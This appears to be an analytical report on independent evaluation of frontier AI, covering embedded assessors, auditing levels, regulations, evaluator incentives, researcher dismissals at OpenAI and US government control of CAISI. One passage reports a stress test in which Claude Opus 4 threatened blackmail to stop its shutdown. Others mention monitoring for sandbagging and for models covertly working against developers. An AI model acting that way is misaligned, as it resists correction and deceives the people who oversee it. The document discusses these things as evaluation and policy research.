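Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-level access in September. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their work:

| Organisation | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether selected models, some unreleased, could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it |
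| Goodfire | Models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |

These projects mainly examine what models tend to do and whether the company would notice. None tests whether a model can help make a weapon. They could still improve a capability verdict indirectly, by showing whether OpenAI's monitors would detect sandbagging.

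OpenAI restricts its assessors more than Anthropic restricts METR. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. According to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

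Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, concludes that the assessments aren't truly independent.

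Mowshowitz (2026) takes a more moderate view in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the programme because the partners are credible and OpenAI set it up voluntarily, but argues that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. That seems right, since an employee investigating a safety problem can usually ask a colleague about it without first checking a list, and unplanned conversations are one of the main reasons to put evaluators inside a company.

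### When access produces evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the main objection to these arrangements in its title. An evaluator can have full access to a company's offices and systems without learning whether a model is dangerous.

In the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit got unusual access to OpenAI's records, but they had only six days on site, spread over three visits. They had more records than they could read, so getting even more would not have helped much. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. According to Mother Jones, one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' analyses often missed key details or were wrong or overconfident.

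Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, thinks evaluators' expertise matters alongside access, as do tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The objection is especially strong for capability verdicts. Suppose an embedded evaluator watches a developer run the invented biology test described earlier, and the model scores 20%. The evaluator can confirm that the developer reported the score honestly, but would need a better test to learn whether the questions cover the obstacles that would stop a real group of novices, or whether better tools would have raised the score to 35%.

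An embedded evaluator can ask for an earlier copy of the model and check whether the later one has become suspiciously worse at biology, find out how many versions of the test the developer tried before choosing which to report, or rerun the test with a larger budget. These checks would be strong evidence, and an outsider with four days and a list of prompts could do almost none of them. Embedded evaluators should therefore report which checks they carried out as well as what they had permission to see.

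### Frontier AI auditing

Embedded evaluators have no standard list of things to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed in January that the industry develop one. The paper defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor would have deep and secure access to non-public information.

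The audit would cover intentional misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. In each area, the auditor would check whether the company's claims were true and whether it followed its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The auditor would also examine computing hardware, decision-making and models that the company uses only internally, because a model can cause harm without being sold.

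An audit therefore has a different purpose from a capability test. A tester might measure how often a new model can complete a simulated attack. An auditor would check whether the company tested the version it released, removed the refusals as it claimed, reported the failed tests as well as the successful ones, and applied the trigger score it had set in advance. The auditor might commission new tests to check a claim, but could also discover a serious problem without running the model, for instance by finding that an executive had changed the trigger after seeing the result.

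Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | How the auditor works | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and can speak mainly about a particular system | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
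| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted about the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's work at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than most earlier assessments were, at least on the questions METR has examined. SecureBio's four days with Astra may not reach AAL-1, since that level reflects the best of what evaluators were already doing.

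Even an audit at AAL-4 could not show that a model lacked a dangerous capability. It would rule out material deception by the company, but an honest company can still choose a bad proxy task or elicit too little of a model's ability. The auditor could catch some of these mistakes by comparing the company's methods with good practice, but good practice doesn't yet exist for several of the premises in an inability argument.

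The proposal deals well with verdicts becoming outdated. Audit findings would state their assumptions and expire automatically when an important one stopped being true. Auditors would also reassess fast-changing products continuously and carry out special reviews after major releases or incidents.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor. A separate body would accredit auditors and could withdraw accreditation, much as an American oversight board supervises the accountants who audit public companies. Some contributors to the proposal work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which might get more work if companies adopted it. This is a reason to look carefully at who would accredit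 auditors, but it doesn't weaken the case for checking companies' claims.

### What the rules require

Governments and companies have begun to make some outside assessment compulsory, or at least to promise it. Their rules differ in who must act and when:

| Rule | What it requires | From when |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign the safety chapter must have independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, with two exceptions | The underlying legal duties have applied since 2 August 2025 |
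| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits | 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Developers need not hire anyone, but the state can designate independent verification organisations | Signed on 9 September 2026 |
| California AB 1405, in its 2025 draft | AI auditors would have to enrol with the state | 2027 |
| White House Accord | Six companies pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator on their safety practices | Signed on 29 September 2026 |

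The European rule is the most specific about testing models. A company can skip the external evaluation if it shows that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies with the Code, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The first exception amounts to a relative capability assessment and has the same weaknesses because the Code judges similarity partly by benchmark scores.

The Code is voluntary, although the AI Act behind it is binding. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. As of January 2026, Meta had refused to sign, and xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rule on external evaluators. This is why NPR could report that the AI Act recommends outside evaluation but doesn't require it.

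The White House Accord is broader but weaker. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it, promising outside assessment as well as monitoring of what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions. A company could keep the promise of outside assessment by hiring an auditor to examine its procedures, without letting anyone test a model for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI presented its four embedded assessments as part of its commitments under the Accord, and those assessments concentrate on alignment and monitoring.

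None of these rules calls for an outside body to certify that a model is above or below a capability threshold. The EU Code comes closest, since external evaluators test for specified risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer must include any available reports from these evaluators in the report it writes for the EU's AI Office. But the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable and argues that its model stays within that limit. The public may see none of this, because the Code requires a published summary only if the model might be riskier than comparable ones already on the European market.

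## Pressure from developers, funders and publicity

An outside evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and internal testers work for the company that wants to sell it, so both have reasons to go easy on the model. Evaluators can also have a reason to make it sound frightening, because frightening results attract attention and donations. There seems to be no public case of a developer making an evaluator reverse a verdict about a dangerous capability. The documented cases of pressure involve companies giving testers too little time, keeping evidence out of published reports and, according to two former OpenAI employees, dismissing staff over their dealings with evaluators.

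### How a developer can affect the result

The best-documented pressure is the release date. SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra, and Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. A short test finds less, so a deadline can favour the developer even if nobody intends it to. How much it favours the developer depends on the burden of proof. A rushed test makes stricter safeguards less likely if they apply only once a test has found the capability, but it should leave them in place if they apply until the developer has shown that the model is below the threshold, as they did for Claude Opus 4. SecureBio promises to say publicly when it had too little access to judge a model properly, so that readers don't mistake a hurried test for a thorough one.

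The developer also decides who gets to test its next model. METR has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with them, NPR reports. No evidence has emerged that METR softened a finding because of this incentive. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes an arrangement in which developers could take tests designed jointly with the US government's AI Safety Institute, then choose whether to share the results with it. A company could therefore keep a bad score from the government without asking the tester to change it, though whether any company did so is unknown.

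Evaluators who work with confidential material often show the developer their report before publishing it. SecureBio lets developers mark confidential business information for removal, but does not let them conceal a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR (2026) let the companies decide which non-public evidence it could disclose, but gave them no editorial control. These rules protect the wording of a conclusion better than the evidence behind it, as Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's assessment in autumn 2026 showed.

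Sometimes the public gets no result from an evaluation. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini using encryption that hid its questions from Google and the model's internal parameters from AVERI. But according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave its findings to Google in a confidential report, and no safety score for Gemini came out.

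Developers also pay some evaluators. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, but payment never depends on the result. A flat fee removes the most direct incentive to favor the company, but the evaluator may still hope to be hired again. Accenture has more at stake, because Anthropic pays for its embedded evaluators and their business relationship also involves promoting Anthropic's tools to companies. NPR found that neither firm's press release about the evaluation mentioned this possible conflict of interest.

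*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recalls a similar double role. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. Accenture's arrangement gives it a reason to soften its findings, though nobody has produced evidence that it has done so.

Career prospects may matter as much as fees. Koivula and Tlaie worry about assessors who hold shares in an AI company, or who later take a job at one they assessed. METR has disclosed that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. Barnes, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, explains that METR competes with AI companies for staff because it needs people who can follow the companies'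 increasingly complicated safety arguments. Evaluators who may later apply to a company have a reason not to embarrass it, though this incentive is plausible rather than documented. For people who already work at a company, the corresponding fear is dismissal.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the two nonprofits that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had also been involved in the investigation.

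In a post that The Indian Express (2026) reprinted, Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The three researchers wrote in a letter that he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, as reported in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

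Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It said an internal investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that there was a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. It also said they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company told staff that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping its promise to bring in outside assessors.

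OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled or which rules they broke. METR declined to comment, so outsiders don't know whether it received anything it shouldn't have. They also don't know whether other employees did the same things and kept their jobs, which would be evidence of a pretext. Both accounts could be partly true. An employee might break a confidentiality rule while trying to answer an evaluator fully, especially if the rule was unclear. The letter asked OpenAI to explain exactly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

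In 2024, OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks whose content was also unclear at the time, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Mowshowitz argues on his blog, thezvi, that the company's record justifies scepticism about its explanation, though he accepts that it may have legal or ethical reasons for saying little. The record is a good reason to ask OpenAI for more evidence, but it doesn't show that the researchers' version is right.

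Whatever the real reason for the dismissals, they could discourage employees from talking to evaluators, and embedded evaluators rely on employees to mention undocumented problems. Balesni said former colleagues had told him that they were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their phones for messages to outsiders. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and that November it named METR as one of the four in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

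### Who pays the evaluators

METR has become much less likely to need a developer's money. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The figures aren't directly comparable, since donors may pay a commitment over several years, but the increase is still large. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR had told donors that each of its three main areas of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026.

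METR's money comes from donors, including foundations, wealthy individuals and the AI Security Institute. One early grant of about $17 million, announced in October 2024, came through the Audacious Project, which pools money from several donors, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR does not accept money from AI companies, or donations that their employees make or direct. It took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face break-in, according to METR's *Featured Research*, which lists the investigation among the risk assessments for which METR accepts no compensation. However, the companies give METR a large amount of free computing on their models, and if they stopped, it would have to pay for that computing or do without it.

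Even with this money, METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Barnes has said it is struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. More donations can make an evaluator less reliant on developers' fees, but they don't quickly create experts with no ties to the developers.

A large donor can also be a source of pressure, because an organisation might hesitate to publish something the donor would dislike. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that Epoch, the nonprofit behind the FrontierMath benchmark, received $22.7 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026, after receiving $3.3 million from it earlier that year. There is no sign that Epoch has held back for this reason, and it lists its large donations publicly, so readers can look for such a pattern.

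For-profit testers are growing as well. CNBC reports that Vals AI, which builds benchmarks for the tasks of particular industries, expanded from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million in August. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that refusing payment for one assessment doesn't guarantee an evaluator's independence, because an unfavourable report could still lose it future business. This is a bigger danger for a firm that sells tests to developers than for one whose customers are deciding whether to use a model. A bank considering an AI system, for example, has good reason to want to know about its faults before buying it.

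### Incentives to sound the alarm

Evaluators often get more publicity for frightening results. Around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, Leicht argued in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that news and social media favour dramatic claims about what a model can do. A headline saying that a model schemes draws almost as much attention if the model does so 1% of the time as if it does so half the time, so evaluators gain little publicity from measuring the rate carefully.

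Leicht thinks developers can benefit too, because a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. A developer might therefore welcome a frightening story about its model but resist a verdict that would require expensive safeguards. He also points out that some funders support both evaluators and the policy organisations that campaign for mandatory evaluations, so opponents can easily dismiss the results as self-serving.

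Leicht mostly reasons from incentives and offers few cases. In one case, a striking result helped attract money. Founders Pledge, which directs donations to charities, justified a $500,000 grant to the nonprofit FAR.AI partly by citing a test in which Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused when someone made the same request directly. But Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points, so the funder may have been rewarding useful work that happened to be alarming.

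Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the British government's institute compared research on scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes human language in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They argued that the ape researchers had read human traits into animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that research on scheming risked the same mistakes. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, they found that many of the AI studies had no hypotheses or control conditions, and that people often exaggerated what the results meant. A control condition would show, for example, whether a model still misbehaved when nothing in its instructions encouraged it to.

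David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, claimed the paper showed that evaluations were based on a method "effectively designed to grab headlines". He also criticised a well-known experiment from May 2025, in which Anthropic gave models access to a fictional man's emails, which showed that he was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

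Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, confirmed part of Sacks's complaint. He said that when the model found a harmless way out, such as emailing the chief executive, the researchers changed the scenario to block it, and they kept doing this until harmful behaviour looked like the best option left. Lynch wanted a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible" so that people would understand the risks, he said, but he pointed out that the model could always have accepted being replaced. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher on the study, said the team had always made it clear that this was a stress test, not normal use.

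Other researchers objected that people were applying the institute's criticisms too broadly. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research felt that his work was being grouped with the other studies. Transformer notes that the institute's paper credited his 2024 study with a strong control condition. Summerfield and colleagues acknowledged that their criticisms did not apply to every study, and wanted better research on scheming because they took the risk seriously. Their paper therefore supports Sacks's claim that some studies used weak methods, but not his attack on evaluations in general.

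The dispute was about propensity, and Lynch's method would be much less objectionable in a test of capability. Testers who want to know whether a model can write a convincing blackmail message should remove every obstacle they can, but they would be wrong to report the result as evidence of what the model tends to do. The results of capability tests can also be exaggerated. Transformer reports that Harry Mayne and colleagues reviewed 445 AI evaluations on many subjects and found that papers often failed to define their concepts and claimed more than their evidence justified.

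Critics also say that some evaluators are too close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and that has long taken AI catastrophe seriously. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports this criticism of people at METR, who are also said to be too close to AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation had ended. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that some of METR's main donors have links to effective altruism, and that Sacks has criticised METR's ties to people and investors connected to Anthropic.

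These ties could lead METR to play down dangers out of friendship with the companies, or to emphasise them to satisfy worried donors. Its published work doesn't fit either suspicion very well. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, though an alarmist could easily have used its faulty measurements as an excuse to say that nobody could tell. It also published an embarrassing account of OpenAI's agents. There could still be a subtler bias in METR's choice of questions to study.

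AI companies and safety officials reply that the field is small and that company staff know how to test models. Robin Bloomfield, whose work on safety cases includes the Assurance 2.0 method, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers. If so, excluding everyone with such a connection would leave too few competent evaluators.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

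Better evidence about how payment affects verdicts comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there had hired and paid private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, persuaded the regulator to try a different system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to it for two years:

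| | Usual system | Experimental system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which made unannounced repeat measurements of 20% of the readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

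Of the readings that the researchers could check under the usual system, 29% falsely showed a factory meeting the pollution standard. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. According to a summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the standard for airborne particles, when the true share was 59%. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report a false pass. Factories responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the biggest cuts.

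Some firms audited factories under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Even under the usual system, the regulator certified the auditors, limited how many years in a row they could audit the same factory and could ban them for false reports. An audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

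Duflo and colleagues can't say which change mattered most, because they introduced all the changes together. They think the changes reinforced each other. Random assignment alone, for example, would not help an auditor whose fee was too small to pay for the tests. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

The general lesson probably applies to AI evaluators whom developers choose and pay. Research on credit ratings, which Duflo and colleagues cite, suggests the same lesson. One study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

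The details would be much harder to transfer. Pollution has a true level, which a second team can measure a few days later. If two teams disagree about an AI model's ability, one may have had better tools. Paying evaluators to match each other could discourage them from trying new ways to draw out a capability, which is one of the most useful things they do. Gujarat also had dozens of certified audit firms, and its regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity. Only a few organisations can test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, and many of them depend on the developer's consent. Unlike the Gujarat auditors, METR does not depend on clients' fees, but it still needs the companies to give it access.

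### Which remedies might work

Publication rights would help most when a developer wants to hide an unfavourable result. SecureBio publishes its own reports alongside the developer's so that readers don't see its findings out of context. An evaluator could go further by agreeing with the developer before testing on which results it will publish, whatever they are. It would still have to redact results that could help an attacker or a competitor, but it can state whether the missing material affected its conclusion, as SecureBio promises to do. The right to publish is less useful, though, if the developer won't invite back an evaluator that uses it.

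Pooled funding would remove the direct link between an evaluator's fee and a favourable report. CNBC reports that Anthropic, an AI developer, thinks pooled or government sources should eventually fund independent evaluation. Industries have pooled such costs before. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Koivula and Tlaie describe this as the origin of Germany's TÜV safety inspectors. An insurer that has to pay for an explosion has a strong reason to want accurate inspections.

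For AI, the main difficulty is deciding who controls the fund. Developers who could cut their contributions after a bad verdict would keep much of their present influence, while a few worried philanthropists might reward alarming results. A compulsory levy, set before anyone knows the results, would avoid both problems but would need a law.

Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator. Licensing alone would not prevent this, as the certified auditors in Gujarat showed. In the United States, the proposed FRONTIER Act would create government-licensed verification organisations, so it matters whether developers could still choose among them. Full random assignment looks impractical while so few evaluators exist, because an expert in cyberattacks can't judge a biology test. A neutral body could instead choose at random among the two or three qualified teams in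 each field, after checking that they can protect the developer's secrets.

Random checks by a second team would be easier to introduce, but a 20% rate would be too low. An evaluator that issued three verdicts a year would have about an even chance of going a year without a check. Repeating every test whose result falls close to a threshold would be better, because a little leniency there can change the verdict. The second team would also show whether better elicitation raises the score, so the repeat tests would be worth paying for even if every evaluator were honest.

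Evaluators can record dissent without anyone first removing the pressure on them. If a company's report gives an 85% chance that its testers matched the attacker, a tester who believes the figure is 60% could say so in the report and name the experiment that would settle it. The classified estimate on Iraq included dissents of this kind, and the doubts about the aluminium tubes turned out to be right. The dissents didn't prevent the war, so readers also have to take dissent seriously.

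A junior employee may not dare to write a dissent. Companies could let testers send dissents directly to the board and to outside evaluators, anonymously if they wish. Companies would also need the clear rules that the dismissed OpenAI researchers asked for, so that employees know what they can tell an evaluator. A company that dismissed someone for saying too much could then point to the rule that person had broken.

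## Government pressure on evaluators

Government evaluators don't depend on developers' fees or donors' grants, but politicians can replace their director, give their work to another agency or stop them from publishing. According to official documents and press reports, the American government did all three to its evaluation institute in 2026. No public evidence shows that anyone altered the institute's findings, though secrecy would make an alteration hard to discover.

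### A new name and a four-day director

In November 2023 the Biden administration founded the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He promised that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping AI systems secure (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

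Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had been expected to shift from safety to speeding up AI. CAISI nevertheless kept testing models, and published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. In May 2026 it also expanded its testing agreements with American developers. Transformer reports that later that month the Commerce Department removed a description of the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation.

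Collin Burns became director of the centre in April 2026 and lost the post within four days. He had been a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Secretary of War had declared it a supply chain risk. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that Burns had to leave because the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department told Mitchell only that, while Burns was still joining, it had decided to move in a different direction. It then chose Chris Fall as director, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

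The two accounts could both be true, because the department never explained why it changed direction. The concern about Burns was legitimate, since CAISI tests Anthropic's models and he would have had to judge his recent employer. The usual remedy is to keep a director out of decisions about the former employer. If the White House removed him because it was quarrelling with Anthropic, the decision was political, and the centre's remaining staff had reason to worry about their own ties to developers.

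### What the June order assigned, and to whom

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Its aims were to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The text of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the main work on advanced models to three bodies: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian ones. They had 60 days to produce two things:

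- **A classified benchmark.** It measures how well models can hack, and comes with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
- **A voluntary framework.** Developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help to choose those partners.

The NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. The order doesn't mention CAISI. The three bodies have to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, but this requirement was added after a May draft that left Commerce out, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The draft also allowed the government 90 days with a model, which some people in the industry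 wanted to cut to 14.

Having the NSA run a hacking test makes sense because few organisations know more about hacking. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same agency helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch a mistake. CISA might have provided some check, but it has had no Senate-confirmed director since the Biden administration. Cybersecurity Dive's *Palantir CISO chosen to lead US cyber security effort* reported in November that the White House seemed to be sidelining CISA in an important AI security initiative.

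The order also leaves gaps in what the government will test, because its benchmark covers hacking but not biological or chemical weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers can decline to take part, that 30 days may be too short to find a danger, and that the order provides no new money. The order leaves unclear which organisation should do the technical work of building the benchmark. Some officials thought the order created a new group to do what CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

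### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the executive order. Gizmodo, summarizing the story, linked the instruction to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing the results within the government. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the story, saying that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

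Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on 26 June. In a letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026), he asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd supported the NSA's role and accepted that foreign governments might steal or sabotage American technology. But he argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had used its reports on DeepSeek to warn American businesses about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. He appealed to competition with China as much as to openness, which suggests that a government can also want publication for national-security reasons.

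The pause had at least one exception. On 23 July CAISI and the British institute published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, the Chinese model that completed one simulated network attack in ten attempts. The government may have allowed this because Moonshot was about to let anyone download the model, so defenders needed a warning and secrecy would have protected little. It may also have been happier to publicise the abilities of a Chinese model than those of an American one. We can't tell from a single report which explanation is right.

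Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason (Financial Express, *Who is Arvind Raman?*). A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and the department expected to name a successor "in the coming weeks" (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*). Arvind Raman, who had become NIST director only on 30 June, took over as acting head. He still held both jobs in November.

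Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August about a different omission (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The administration's own AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeated the party's talking points and to publish evaluations "as appropriate", but CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing this information. Khanna asked for answers by 1 September on whether the centre would still test for propaganda, why it had lost two directors and why officials had blocked its reports.

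Khanna's letter is weaker evidence about Fall, because one passage describes him as having resigned while another cites reports that the White House had ousted him. The official explanation that his appointment was temporary could be true, but with no successor ready, his departure still left the centre without stable leadership just as other agencies were taking over part of its work.

A White House official announced in early August that the voluntary testing framework had met its deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The government had still not published the framework in September. In October the Federation of American Scientists complained that the order does not publicly define a covered model and that nobody has established criteria for becoming a trusted partner. A developer could therefore join without being able to explain to its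 customers what the government had tested.

### Closer to the White House

The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in October, to match Trump's preferred term for AI. Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that the force has no authority from Congress. Scott Kupor, the force's vice chair, told CNBC that the government would not simply wait for companies to report that they had done their work. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggests that outside auditors might report to company boards while officials check that companies comply.

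The White House was also planning to move three senior CAISSI officials out of Commerce and have them report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official said poor coordination with Commerce had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI.

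On 8 November, the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who remained anonymous to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI. Critics worried that officials might change or suppress findings to please the technology industry.

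Others thought the arrangement could bring the centre more attention and money. This is a serious argument, because CAISI had little influence when it was further away, and evaluators' independence does little good if nobody consults them. In June the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. But Transformer found that the tests had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

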